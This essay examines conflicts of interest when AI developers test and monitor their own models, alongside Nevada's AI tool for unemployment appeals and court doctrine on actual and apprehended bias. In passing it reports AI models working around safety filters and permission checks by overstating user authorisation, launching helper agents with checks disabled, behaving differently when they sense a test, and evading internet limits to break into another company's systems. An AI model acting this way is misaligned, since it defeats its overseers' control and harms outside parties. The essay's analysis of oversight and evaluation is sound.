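# Conflicts of interest when the overseen party builds the oversight tools

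## How an overseen party comes to build its own oversight

Oversight normally depends on separating the person who checks from the person who acts. Auditors examine accounts that someone else prepared, and appeal judges review rulings that someone else made. A conflict of interest is a stake or role that could keep a person or body from judging a question on its merits, such as checking one's own work. Artificial intelligence has created several new conflicts of interest. Companies that build AI models also run many of the safety tests on them and build the software that monitors them at work. Governments have begun to buy AI tools that help decide disputes in which a government department is a party.

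An overseen party may build or buy its own oversight tools for practical reasons rather than to avoid scrutiny. A developer holds the unreleased model and employs the people who trained it, and outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. A department with thousands of unheard appeals and too few staff wants a faster way to process them. Each has the material and the budget to get the tool it needs.

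### A developer, a monitor and a benefits office

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a document describing a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are two forms of one model. Fable is for the public, while Mythos, which has fewer blocks on dangerous uses, is for vetted users. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. It also wrote the thresholds that separate tolerable results from alarming ones, and it rated the remaining risk. For instance, it judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel biological weapon. It rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that the model's makers did not intend, as "low", having earlier rated it "very low".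 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published a month before, listed updated thresholds for two kinds of danger and a review in which Claude, the model family being assessed, examined the risk assessment.

Anthropic's staff also use these models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. No team of people could read everything that such agents do, so the company relies on automated monitoring. A monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that watches another model's outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. When a developer uses its own model as the monitor, the same company has trained both the monitor and the model it watches. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In a very few cases, the model launched helper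 agents with permission checks switched off. These cases together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the monitoring found no long-term deception. The figure covers only what the monitor noticed, and Anthropic, which reports it, built both the agent and the monitor.

In Nevada, the overseen party is the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation. People who are refused unemployment benefit by the department can appeal to a referee, who also works for it. The department has bought a Google tool to draft the referee's ruling. This is a form of adjudication AI, which is software that makes, recommends or shapes decisions on individual claims, benefits, penalties or disputes. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the hearing takes place over Zoom, and the software compares a transcript with relevant cases and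 with state and federal law, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify. The tool costs $2.6 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials told the paper that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review adds another 10 to 30. The launch was still weeks away when AP (2026) carried the story on 10 March. A later opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the consultant Bryan Driscoll, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as already in use.

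The referee's ruling matters more than a ruling on a first appeal usually does. According to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's, so whatever shapes the draft may well shape the final outcome.

### Where influence enters

An overseen party can affect a finding without anyone lying, through the design of the test or tool, the data, the choice of evaluator, payment, access, publication, or the response to a bad result.

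The design of a test can hide the overseen party's own errors. Nevada's contract required a 90 percent success rate and counted a ruling as a success when state workers deemed it correct. If those workers had for years misread the provision on what counts as good cause for leaving a job, a tool that repeated their misreading would score higher than one that read the statute correctly. The choice of threshold can also determine the result. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. To reach even the "low concern" level, a model must meet all five criteria for all ten target pathogens. Mythos 5.1 did so for one, so it would have crossed a threshold set at a single pathogen. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts much and plans to drop it. It also published the model's scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two other virology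 tasks, both above the company's own threshold of 0.80.

The choice of test cases can matter as much as the passing score. Nevada's department has been testing its tool on old appeals. As an invented example, a tool might get 95 percent of simple cases right and 70 percent of complicated ones. On a sample of 80 simple and 20 complicated appeals, it would get 76 and 14 right, which is exactly the 90 percent needed to pass. On a sample with 50 of each, it would score 82.5 percent and fail. An official who picks the tidiest files because they are easiest to process can therefore change the result without meaning to.

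The choice of evaluator can shape the result more subtly, because honest experts disagree. Anthropic asked chemistry specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan a chemical attack. Two rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0 out of 4. Anthropic reported the split. If it had hired only the sceptic, or only the other two, it could have truthfully reported no disagreement.

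A developer that pays for an evaluation can affect the result by how much testing time it buys, even if the evaluator has no wish to please it. Suppose a developer pays an outside firm for two weeks of testing, and on the ninth day a tester notices something odd in the logs. Investigating it would take another two weeks, which the developer has not paid for. The firm reports that it confirmed no serious problem, which is accurate. The firm would also like to be hired again, which may affect how hard it pushes for more time. Such doubts have reached the general press. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes questions about the field's independence just as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with it.

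Developers' access rules have already distorted published results, and not always in the developer's favour. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers switched on. These filters detect risky requests and can pass them to an older model. The security firm Gray Swan tested how well Fable 5.1 resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads while coding. Of the requests that got a valid response, 95% went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 9.26% of all attempts, but in none of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rerouting made Fable 5.1 look worse than it was, though in a test of dangerous abilities it would make a model look weaker, and therefore safer. Anthropic disclosed the effect in this case, but outsiders may not find it so easy to detect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the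 earlier Fable 5, describes refusals and the same rerouting to Opus 4.8, which one Anthropic product recorded in a separate log entry. Some evaluators withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep copies for 30 days.

Publication is the easiest route, because a party can leave something out without saying anything false. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for a state technology award, describes a successful implementation that cut decision times by up to 75%. It lists case consistency as "Significantly Improved", without a figure, and gives no error rate. The following March, The Nevada Independent reported that poor accuracy had prolonged the rollout, and that in testing the tool had sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law or missed some of the appeal documents. The director says both faults are fixed. Someone who read only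 the award entry would not learn that accuracy had been a problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a milder complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a choice. Cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour shifted, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how much to discount the good results.

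An overseen party may also decide how to respond to a bad result. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic ties to the second tier of its harmful-manipulation scale. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Those reasons are respectable, and a body with no product to launch might have accepted them too, or it might have treated the threshold as crossed until a better test showed otherwise. Nevada's department does act on some bad results, and it dropped a separate AI project for invoices that fell short of expectations. But a poor invoicing tool costs the department money, while a wrong appeal ruling first harms the person without a job.

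### Interest, bias and error

These examples are evidence that the people involved have an interest in the result, not that they are biased. An interest comes from someone's position. Anthropic gains if its model looks safe enough to sell, whatever its staff think while they test it. Bias is judging with a mind already closed or leaning to one side. An error is a finding that doesn't match the truth, and anyone can make one.

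A conflict of interest, an error and a bias can each occur without the others. When Anthropic raised its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", it had an obvious interest and decided against it. In its work for earlier system cards, Gray Swan mistakenly labelled some runs "without thinking" after a change in default settings had left the model's extended reasoning on. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted that outcome. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected an error in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where the summary had given the alignment risk as "low" and the body had given it as "very low". Anthropic was an interested party, but the error hurt its own case. A referee who decides before the hearing is biased even if she reaches the right answer.

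Outsiders often cannot tell these faults apart. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its internal tests, caught several recent incidents of model misbehaviour. It has since looked for blind spots and reports thin coverage of very long tasks and multi-agent scenarios. Honest oversight of a fast-moving technology would leave gaps like these, but so would a company that was not especially keen to find such incidents.

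People use the word "bias" for quite different things. In the Nevada debate, a state workers' union warned that AI tools use "biased data that can produce biased results". This is algorithmic bias, in which a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Driscoll's worry is automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output even when it is wrong. *The Rule Against Bias* (Groves, 2009) explains that the legal rule requires a decision-maker to approach a matter with an open mind, free of prejudgment and prejudice. A benefits tool could lean towards upholding the department's refusals equally for every ethnic group. It would pass a discrimination audit and still raise the legal worry. Another tool might fail claimants with strong accents because their transcripts come out garbled, though the department gains nothing by it. The algorithmic and legal senses overlap when a decision-maker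 is prejudiced against a group, since prejudice is one form of legal bias. But the tests of political even-handedness and social bias in Anthropic's system card concern the model's treatment of people and opinions, not whether Anthropic is a fair judge of its own model.

Independence is also distinct from impartiality. Impartiality is the state of mind of someone who decides only on the merits, and independence is the framework that protects that state of mind and lets the public trust it. Groves takes this distinction from Baroness Hale's opinion in the House of Lords case *Gillies*. A Nevada referee may be impartial even though the department pays her salary and her director promotes the software she uses, while a referee from a wholly separate agency might despise benefit claimants. According to Groves, a successful complaint about one decision-maker's partiality usually removes that person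 from the case, whereas successful complaints about institutional independence have led to considerable reform. Groves also cites the legal scholar William Lucy, who doubts that independence and impartiality can be separated so cleanly, because impartiality belongs to the process as well as the person. Lucy's doubt has some force where software drafts the ruling, since much of the process is then fixed before any referee opens the file.

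### Why borrow a legal test

Courts have long had to deal with arrangements that look wrong when nobody can prove a bad motive, so they recognise two kinds of bias. Actual bias requires clear evidence that the decision-maker's mind was closed, which is hard to get without a near-confession. Apprehended bias requires only that a fair-minded and informed observer might reasonably fear partiality. The court looks at the circumstances from outside and need not find that anyone behaved badly. Groves notes that this also makes the finding easier for a judge to reach.

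A test based on observable facts suits AI oversight well. Outsiders cannot know the motives of a developer's safety staff, who may be entirely sincere, but they can see who wrote the threshold, picked the test cases and decided what to publish. Such a test allows them to criticize an arrangement without accusing the people in it. But Groves argues that judges often attribute their own opinions to the test's hypothetical observer.

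The bias rule binds courts and public decision-makers, including tribunals, ministers, local councils and prison officials. Groves also lists private arbitrators, who settle disputes between other people. Nevada's referees are public decision-makers too, but they are governed by American due process law rather than the English and Australian cases Groves discusses. An AI company that tests its own model holds none of these positions. People can still use the rule as a standard for judging a private company, but it has no legal force there and gives nobody grounds to ask a court to strike down a system card.

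The borrowing is also imperfect because an evaluation is a measurement that a second laboratory can repeat with the same model and test, whereas a court's ruling settles a dispute and the losing side cannot simply hold the trial again with a different judge. A stake in the outcome may therefore be more tolerable in a developer's test report than in a benefits ruling, provided that somebody outside the company can run the test again.

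## The legal tests for actual and apprehended bias

The High Court of Australia, the country's final court of appeal, requires a person who complains of apprehended bias to explain how a conflict of interest could change the decision. Showing that the conflict exists is not enough.

### Actual bias

A person who alleges actual bias must prove what was in the decision-maker's mind. The High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Jia* (2001) shows how hard that is. Jia Legeng, a Chinese national, came to Australia on a student visa. In 1995 a jury convicted him of four offences against a former partner, including sexual penetration without consent, and he was sentenced to six years and three months. Officials then refused him a visa because they considered him not to be of good character. A tribunal twice disagreed, taking a much milder view of his crimes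 than the criminal courts had.

In April 1997 the immigration minister told a radio interviewer that he didn't believe people were of good character if they had been imprisoned for significant crimes. He also wrote to the tribunal's president to complain about its approach. In June he cancelled Jia's visa himself. A majority of a Federal Court appeal bench found that the minister had a closed mind, but the High Court overturned that finding.

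Under the High Court's test, prejudgment amounts to actual bias only if the decision-maker is so committed to a conclusion that no evidence or argument could change it. Jia's lawyers had argued that an inclination should be enough. Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Gummow rejected this because decision-makers often start with an inclination, and sometimes announce it, without anyone suspecting them of bias.

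The minister's letter to the tribunal could be read in his favour. In it, he described the seriousness of a crime as "a primary consideration" to which the tribunal had given too little weight. Someone who thought a conviction settled the matter automatically would have no reason to talk about weight. His officials had also reminded him of the tribunal's findings, Jia's supporters and the hardship that removal might cause.

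People rarely say that nothing could change their mind, so a court usually has to infer it. Higgins and Levy, in *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Decision Making*, note that usually only the judge knows whether bias affected a ruling, and that even the judge won't know if the bias is unconscious. In a companion case about a man named White, the Federal Court had held it against the minister that he gave no evidence about his state of mind. The High Court overturned that ruling too.

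Jia also argued apprehended bias and lost. The High Court later explained that the minister was a politician who answered to voters and Parliament, and that it would be artificial to expect him to sound as neutral as a judge. *Apprehended Bias in Australian Administrative Law* (2010) describes it as settled law that courts use the same basic test for judges and public officials, but that what the test demands varies with the role.

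### Apprehended bias and the judges' bank shares

The usual statement of the test comes from the High Court of Australia's *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000). A judge must stand aside if a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear that the judge might not decide the question impartially. Lawyers call this the "double might" test. It requires a real possibility of partiality rather than a probability.

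The High Court heard together two appeals about judges with an interest in shares of the Australia and New Zealand Banking Group, a large listed bank. In the first, the judge was a beneficiary of a family trust that held the shares. The bank was not a party, but it stood to gain from the result as a creditor of the bankrupt man in the case. The judge was also a customer of the bank, according to the Federal Court of Australia. In the second appeal, brought by a company called Clenae, the bank was a party and the judge owned the shares himself. Leung and Rhee (2025), in *SunshineLoans Pty Ltd v ASIC*, recount that he inherited them from his mother after hearing the case but before giving judgment.

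The High Court held that Australian law has no rule automatically disqualifying a judge who has a financial interest of this kind. Someone who objects must identify what might lead the judge to decide the case other than on its merits, and must explain the logical connection between that interest or influence and the feared departure from the merits. The objectors could point to the shares but could not show the connection, because neither case could realistically affect the value of shares in so large a bank. Suppose a bank has a billion shares, a judge owns a thousand of them, and the bank wins a case worth $10 million. Even if the whole sum went to shareholders, the judge's portion would be $10.

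Later judgments separate out a further step that *Ebner* had mentioned only in passing. The court now works through three:

1. It identifies the factor that might lead the decision-maker to decide other than on the merits.
2. It looks for a logical connection between that factor and the feared departure.
3. It considers whether a fair-minded observer's fear of that departure would be reasonable.

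### The judge who called a witness "preposterous"

In March 2026 the High Court applied these steps to a judge who had made very harsh remarks. *Recusal in civil penalty proceedings*, by Gadens, the solicitors who acted for the financial regulator ASIC, gives the background. SunshineLoans, which made small loans, had charged borrowers $35 to reschedule payments, under a term in hundreds of thousands of contracts. ASIC said the fee was illegal. The Federal Court split the case in two, deciding first whether the company had broken the law and leaving any penalty for later.

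Justice Derrington found against the company. He described the evidence of one of its directors, Mr Powe, as "preposterous" and found that Powe had not tried to give it honestly. ASIC then asked for penalties of $10.5 million. The company planned to call Powe again, so it asked the judge to stand aside.

According to the summary of the High Court of Australia's decision in *SunshineLoans Pty Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2026), the company argued that the judge, Derrington, might be hostile to it and that he might not fairly evaluate Powe's new evidence. Derrington rejected the charge of hostility but stood aside anyway, because he thought it improper to assess Powe's credibility a second time. A Federal Court appeal bench told him, by two votes to one, to return to the case. All seven High Court judges agreed with the majority.

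Ashurst's *Australian High Court confirms the test for apprehended bias*, a law firm's account, explains why each argument failed. The argument about Powe lacked a logical connection. Derrington had disbelieved Powe on particular issues but had made no general finding about his character. Derrington was also entitled to use those findings at the penalty stage as part of deciding the case on its merits. The argument about hostility failed because the fear of bias was not reasonable. Each remark dealt with a point the company had raised, and a fair-minded reader would not take it for animosity.

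*Firm Views But Fair Mind* (Chung, 2026) quotes two of the judges on what open-mindedness means in a two-stage case. Justice Jagot expected the judge who had found the breaches to have a mind "firmly closed" about them and open to persuasion about the penalty. Justice Beech-Jones compared that judge to a criminal judge who disbelieves and convicts an accused person, then hears his evidence again before passing sentence. Justice Edelman thought a judge might go too far by suggesting that he would disregard a witness's later evidence whatever it was.

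Several members of the court mentioned that keeping the same judge also saves time. But Ashurst reports Edelman's warning that "natural justice is not subservient to efficiency". An institution may adopt an arrangement because it is convenient, but that doesn't make the arrangement look impartial.

### The officer who prosecuted and then sat on the panel

The complaint succeeded in *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015), in the High Court of Australia, even though nobody had said anything as harsh. Tania Isbester owned a Staffordshire terrier called Izzy. In August 2012 two of her dogs attacked another dog, and a person who tried to pull one of them away suffered a finger wound. In June 2013 Kirsten Hughes, the council's Co-ordinator of Local Laws, learned that the investigation was unfinished.

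Hughes told staff to find out which dog had caused the injury and personally spoke to the complainant. She decided that the council should bring six charges, signed some of them, and instructed its solicitors on the prosecution and on which guilty pleas to accept. In September 2013 Isbester pleaded guilty to a charge that Izzy had attacked a person and caused serious injury.

The council could have asked the magistrate to order the dog's destruction, but it followed its usual practice of convening a panel of its own officers. Hughes decided that the panel should meet, arranged the hearing and drafted the letter telling Isbester about it. She then sat on the panel with a council director, Angelo Kourambas, and a manager, Steven Dickson. She gave the panel evidence, including some she had gathered on whether the dog could return to Isbester's house. Her colleagues also had her notes of the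 court hearing, which recorded the magistrate's adverse comments about Isbester. Hughes agreed that she had played a major role in the panel's long discussion. Kourambas then gave the instruction to destroy the dog, and Hughes drafted the reasons for him to sign.

A trial judge and three appeal judges in Victoria saw no apprehended bias. All five High Court judges did, and they quashed the decision.

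The council argued that Hughes's interest as a prosecutor had ended with the guilty plea because the fate of the dog was a separate question. The High Court found this unrealistic. If the council had asked the magistrate for a destruction order, an observer would certainly have expected Hughes to care whether the magistrate granted it. She had no less reason to care when the panel considered the same question, and she had done more than anyone to bring it before the panel.

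The council also said that Hughes had no personal stake, unlike the people in two older cases on which Isbester relied. In *Dickason v Edwards* (1910), an official of a friendly society sat on the committee that heard a charge that someone had insulted him. In *Stollery v Greyhound Racing Control Board* (1972), a racing manager who had accused a dog owner of trying to bribe him stayed in the room while his fellow board members considered the charge. Nobody had insulted Hughes or offered her a bribe, but the four judges who wrote the main judgment said that a personal interest need not involve money or injured feelings. A prosecutor may want others to confirm that an offence took place or that a particular penalty is right. An AI developer's safety staff could have a similar interest in being proved right about their earlier work.

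Hughes's diligence did not defeat the claim of apprehended bias either. The trial judge had found that she simply did her job carefully, and the High Court did not dispute it. The judges said they were not implying anything about how she had in fact approached the decision. Her diligence might have helped the council defeat an allegation of actual bias, but it has little bearing on what an observer might fear from someone in her position.

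The council's remaining argument was that Kourambas, not Hughes, had made the decision. The High Court replied that her interest might have affected his decision as well as her own. In *Stollery*, the manager's mere presence in the room was enough to invalidate the board's decision, because he was influential and might have inhibited the others. Hughes was more involved than the manager, who had taken no part in the discussion, because she had joined in the discussion and written the reasons.

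This is a case of incompatible roles, which the High Court treats differently from a financial interest. A person who objects to a judge's shares has to explain how they could affect the ruling, and nobody could do so in *Ebner*. When a prosecutor helps decide the penalty, the connection is obvious from the role. The judges said disqualification would seem to be the only possible outcome in such a case, because the logical connection will always be present.

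SunshineLoans and Hughes's case both had a first stage on whether somebody broke the law and a second on what should happen to them, and in each case the same person took part in both stages. Derrington could stay although he had called a witness dishonest, because he had been a judge at both stages. Hughes had been a prosecutor at the first stage, so she was disqualified even though nobody accused her of saying anything harsh.

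Councils sometimes get more latitude than judges. In an earlier case, *McGovern v Ku-ring-gai Council*, two councillors had spoken strongly in favour of a building application before voting on it. A New South Wales appeal judge said that an observer would expect little more of them than an absence of personal interest and a willingness to give the matter genuine consideration. Knox relied on this standard, but the High Court confined it to complaints that officials had made up their minds too early, so it did not excuse an official who held two incompatible roles.

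### How one person's influence reaches the outcome

Justice Gageler, now Chief Justice, agreed with the result in *Isbester* but suggested another way to put the test when several people or stages contribute to a decision. Under his version, the court considers the integrity of the whole process, rather than the mind of one decision-maker as in the usual wording, and asks whether a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear that the decision will not result from a neutral evaluation of the merits.

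On this approach, the logical connection has two parts. The person who objects must explain how the factor might affect the participant, and then how that effect might influence the final outcome. Prosecuting Isbester might have left Hughes unable to consider the dog's fate dispassionately, which might have affected the views she expressed on the panel. Those views might have influenced the panel's recommendation, and then Kourambas when he accepted it. Gageler thought that an observer could reasonably fear each of these effects, and he needed no evidence of what anyone actually thought.

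Even a very slight connection between an interest and a decision can be enough to overturn the decision. Gageler cited a 1924 English case about a road collision, in which magistrates were trying one driver for a crime while their clerk's firm of solicitors acted for the other driver in a civil claim. When the magistrates left to consider their verdict, the clerk went with them, bringing his notes in case they wanted to consult him. They didn't, and he carefully avoided mentioning the case, but the higher court still set the conviction aside.

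An interested person's contact with a case does not always invalidate the decision. When that person isn't the final decision-maker, Gageler wrote, a court must examine the part they played. Taking part in the substantive discussion, or being present for it, will ordinarily be enough to invalidate the decision. The law on groups had previously been less clear. *Apprehended Bias in Australian Administrative Law* notes uncertainty over an earlier judicial statement that one biased member could undo a group's decision even after being outvoted. The High Court returned to indirect influence in *CNY17* (2019). CommBar Matters' *Apprehended Bias and the Fast Track Review of Visa Refusals* recounts that a department in that case sent irrelevant and prejudicial material to the body reviewing a visa refusal.

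Gageler also quoted a 1941 American report on why investigators should not help decide cases. They may introduce facts they discovered privately and that nobody tested at the hearing. They may also have spent so long building one side of a case that they can no longer judge it dispassionately. The first problem concerns evidence, and it would remain even if the investigator had no stake in the result.

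### England, the United States and Strasbourg

English law is stricter about some interests. In *Dimes v Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside rulings by the Lord Chancellor in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares, although nobody believed the shares had influenced him. In *Pinochet (No 2)* (1999), it extended the rule beyond financial interests. It set aside a decision on whether the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet could be extradited because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was a director of a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had joined the case against Pinochet. Higgins and Levy describe the resulting rule as a presumption of bias when a judge has a financial interest in a case or belongs to one of the parties to it, with an exception for trivial sums.

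For other kinds of interest, English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias (*Porter v Magill*, 2001). The Australian wording is slightly easier to satisfy because it requires only that the observer *might* reasonably fear bias.

American cases rest on the constitutional guarantee of due process. *Tumey v Ohio* (1927) concerned a village mayor who tried people for breaking the Prohibition laws and received a fee only when he convicted them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. In *Ward v Village of Monroeville* (1972), the mayor did not profit personally, but the fines he imposed supplied a major part of the village's income, and he was responsible for its finances. The Court held that this too denied the accused due process. It also rejected the argument that a fresh trial in another court would remedy this,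 because the accused was entitled to a neutral judge at the first trial.

American law lets agencies combine roles more freely than *Isbester* does. In *Withrow v Larkin* (1975), a Wisconsin medical board investigated a doctor and then proposed to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Supreme Court held that this combination did not by itself breach due process, since the law presumes that officials are honest. A federal statute goes further than the Constitution requires. As Gageler noted in *Isbester*, it bars agency employees who investigate or prosecute a case from helping to decide it.

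*Caperton v Massey* (2009) concerned a West Virginia judge who had received about $3 million in campaign support linked to one of the parties while its case was pending. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that he should have stood aside. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion relied on a realistic view of human psychology instead of proof that the money had influenced him. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, listed 40 questions he thought the majority had left unanswered. Higgins and Levy pick out the question of whether a court should take the perspective of a reasonable person, a reasonable lawyer or a reasonable judge.

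The European Court of Human Rights pays more attention to how a tribunal is set up. It considers how members get their posts, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the body appears independent. In *Findlay v United Kingdom* (1997), a British soldier complained about his court martial. One senior officer had decided on the charges, appointed the prosecutor and chosen the panel from officers who ranked below him. The sentence took effect only when he confirmed it. The court ruled for Findlay because the officer's powers over the panel were enough to cast doubt on its independence. It made no finding that any panel member had favoured the prosecution.

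### Necessity, waiver and statute

Even a justified fear of bias doesn't always disqualify the decision-maker. One exception is necessity, which applies when nobody else can act. In *Dimes*, for example, an appeal to the House of Lords could not go ahead until the Lord Chancellor had signed a formal order. Nobody else had the power to sign, so his signature was valid despite his shares.

Before the Clenae case reached the High Court, a Victorian court gave necessity a wider meaning and let the judge finish the case after he inherited shares in the bank. Leung and Rhee explain that he had watched a key witness give evidence, the witness's credibility was central, and a new judge would have had to hear everything again. On the High Court's view of the shares, he needed no exception. Before the ruling in SunshineLoans, Leung and Rhee proposed a broader principle based on Clenae, which would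 allow a judge to continue whenever that is reasonably necessary to protect a compelling public interest. In SunshineLoans, the High Court found no reasonable fear of bias, so it had no need for an exception.

A wide necessity exception would let an institution assign an interested person to a case, wait until replacing them had become expensive, and then plead necessity. *Isbester* offers some protection against this. Gageler pointed out that the council did not need to set up a panel and, having set one up, did not need to put Hughes on it.

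The people affected can also waive the objection. A party who knows the facts and carries on without complaint generally can't object after losing. But nobody can waive an objection to an interest they don't know about, so waiver depends on disclosure.

A legislature can also displace the rule. In *Ebner* the High Court repeated an earlier statement that nobody can use natural justice to stop a tribunal from doing what a statute requires. The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned similarly in *Ocean Port Hotel v British Columbia* (2001). An appeal board had upheld a two-day suspension of a hotel's liquor licence, and the hotel objected that the government could dismiss the board's members at will. The court accepted the arrangement because the province's legislature had chosen it and no constitutional guarantee of independence applied to a licensing body of this kind.

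Legislatures have less freedom with courts. Leung and Rhee note that under the Australian Constitution, procedural fairness is a defining characteristic of a court, which Parliament can't remove. For administrative bodies, much depends on whether the statute requires the arrangement. The Victorian law in *Isbester* allowed the council to order a dog's destruction, but it did not require the council to let the prosecutor help decide.

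### Whose eyes does the court look through?

Higgins and Levy argue that the law of apprehended bias has two purposes and serves neither well. It is meant to reduce the real risk of biased decisions, which would require evidence about how people think, and to preserve public confidence, which would require evidence about what the public believes. Judges use neither kind of evidence and instead supply the observer's knowledge and opinions themselves, much as Groves complained.

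Judges often make the fair-minded observer very knowledgeable. In *Taylor v Lawrence* (2002), an English judge had accepted free help with a will from the law firm representing one of the parties before him. The Court of Appeal held that an observer who understood the traditions of the legal profession could not conceivably suspect him of favouring that firm's client, though plenty of people outside the profession might. Higgins and Levy compare judges' use of the observer to a puppeteer asking a puppet for its opinion of the puppeteer.

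Higgins and Levy draw on experiments that suggest that judicial confidence is misplaced. In one, 167 American magistrate judges considered an injury worth far more than $75,000. Some were first told that the defendant had tried to have the case dismissed for falling below that sum, an uninformative claim. Those judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. In another experiment, Minnesota judges set a median award of $1.75 million against a Wisconsin company and $1 million against a local one for the same conduct. Higgins and Levy suggest that a similar loyalty could affect judges who hear complaints about other judges. This is plausible, but the experiment involved out-of-state businesses, not colleagues.

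Research on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, is directly relevant to SunshineLoans. A judge who has found a witness dishonest may well be slower to believe him next time, even if the judge phrased the first finding politely. The High Court answered that the earlier finding is a legitimate part of the case. Higgins and Levy discuss a similar answer in English law and call it "exclusively legal" because it does not reduce the psychological risk.

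Disagreements among judges lend the criticism some support. *Clarity and Complexity* argues that Australian judges can agree on the principles of bias and still easily disagree about how to apply them. Four Victorian judges thought a fair-minded observer would have no reasonable fear about Hughes, and five High Court judges thought the opposite. In SunshineLoans, the first four judges to consider the question split evenly before the High Court ruled seven to nil. It would be strange for experienced judges to differ this much if they were describing a real person's settled opinions.

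Yet Higgins and Levy concede that, because courts can't see into a judge's mind, a reasonable suspicion may be the best available substitute for proof, even though it will sometimes condemn an impartial judge or miss a biased one. They accept that any workable legal system must tolerate some risk of bias, and that the psychology does not necessarily call for more disqualifications. They also acknowledge that nobody has measured what the public thinks about when judges should stand aside, so the imagined observer's view may be closer to public opinion than they suspect, or further from it. Judges are not always lenient with themselves, either. Derrington applied the test to his own case and stood aside, but other judges sent him back.

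The objection is stronger against some uses of the test than others. It is strong when a court must decide whether "preposterous" is too harsh a word, because an imaginary observer adds very little to such a fine judgement about tone. It is weaker when the question is whether the same person brought the charges and sat on the panel, which is a matter of record. Higgins and Levy themselves want a written code, informed by psychology and opinion research, that lists the situations in which a judge must stand aside. The ban on prosecutors helping to decide their own cases already works much like an entry in such a code.

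## The view that developers can test and watch their own models

AI developers defend testing their own models mainly on practical grounds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues in a report on third-party assessments that outside assessors complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. The Forum says outsiders can check a developer's results, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, such as in biological weapons. But the developer decides when to bring them in and how much to show them.

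### The developers' case

Internal teams can start testing a model long before outsiders can see it, and they have the computing power for demanding tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, before releasing it. Staff retrained the model themselves to find the worst a malicious user could make it do in areas such as biology and hacking. Few organisations outside the big AI companies have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. It changed the experiment in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

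Outsiders can also make a dangerous model look safe by testing it badly. A model that acts as an agent works through a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of a long task and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) argues that a weak harness or a small budget hides what a model can do. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in simulated hacking exercises from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still improving at the larger budget. The people who trained a model usually know best how to get the most out of it. This strengthens the case for letting developers test their own models, because the worst mistake in safety testing is to miss a dangerous ability.

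OpenAI advises outside evaluators on how to draw out its models' abilities, and it asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This advice probably improves the evaluators' tests, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over those tests.

Secrecy is another reason to keep testing inside the company. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, or of how someone broke its safeguards, could help a reader who wants to cause harm. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, and it warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests without learning a company's trade secrets. It adds that repeating a full set of evaluations takes a lot of time and computing, and that few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity.

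Monitoring is even harder to hand over to outsiders. The Forum notes that an outside review of a safety argument captures a single point in time and may miss later changes. A monitor has to run continuously inside the company's systems, often on customers' private data. An outsider could audit it, but the developer is the obvious choice to operate it. The arrangement can still fail badly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

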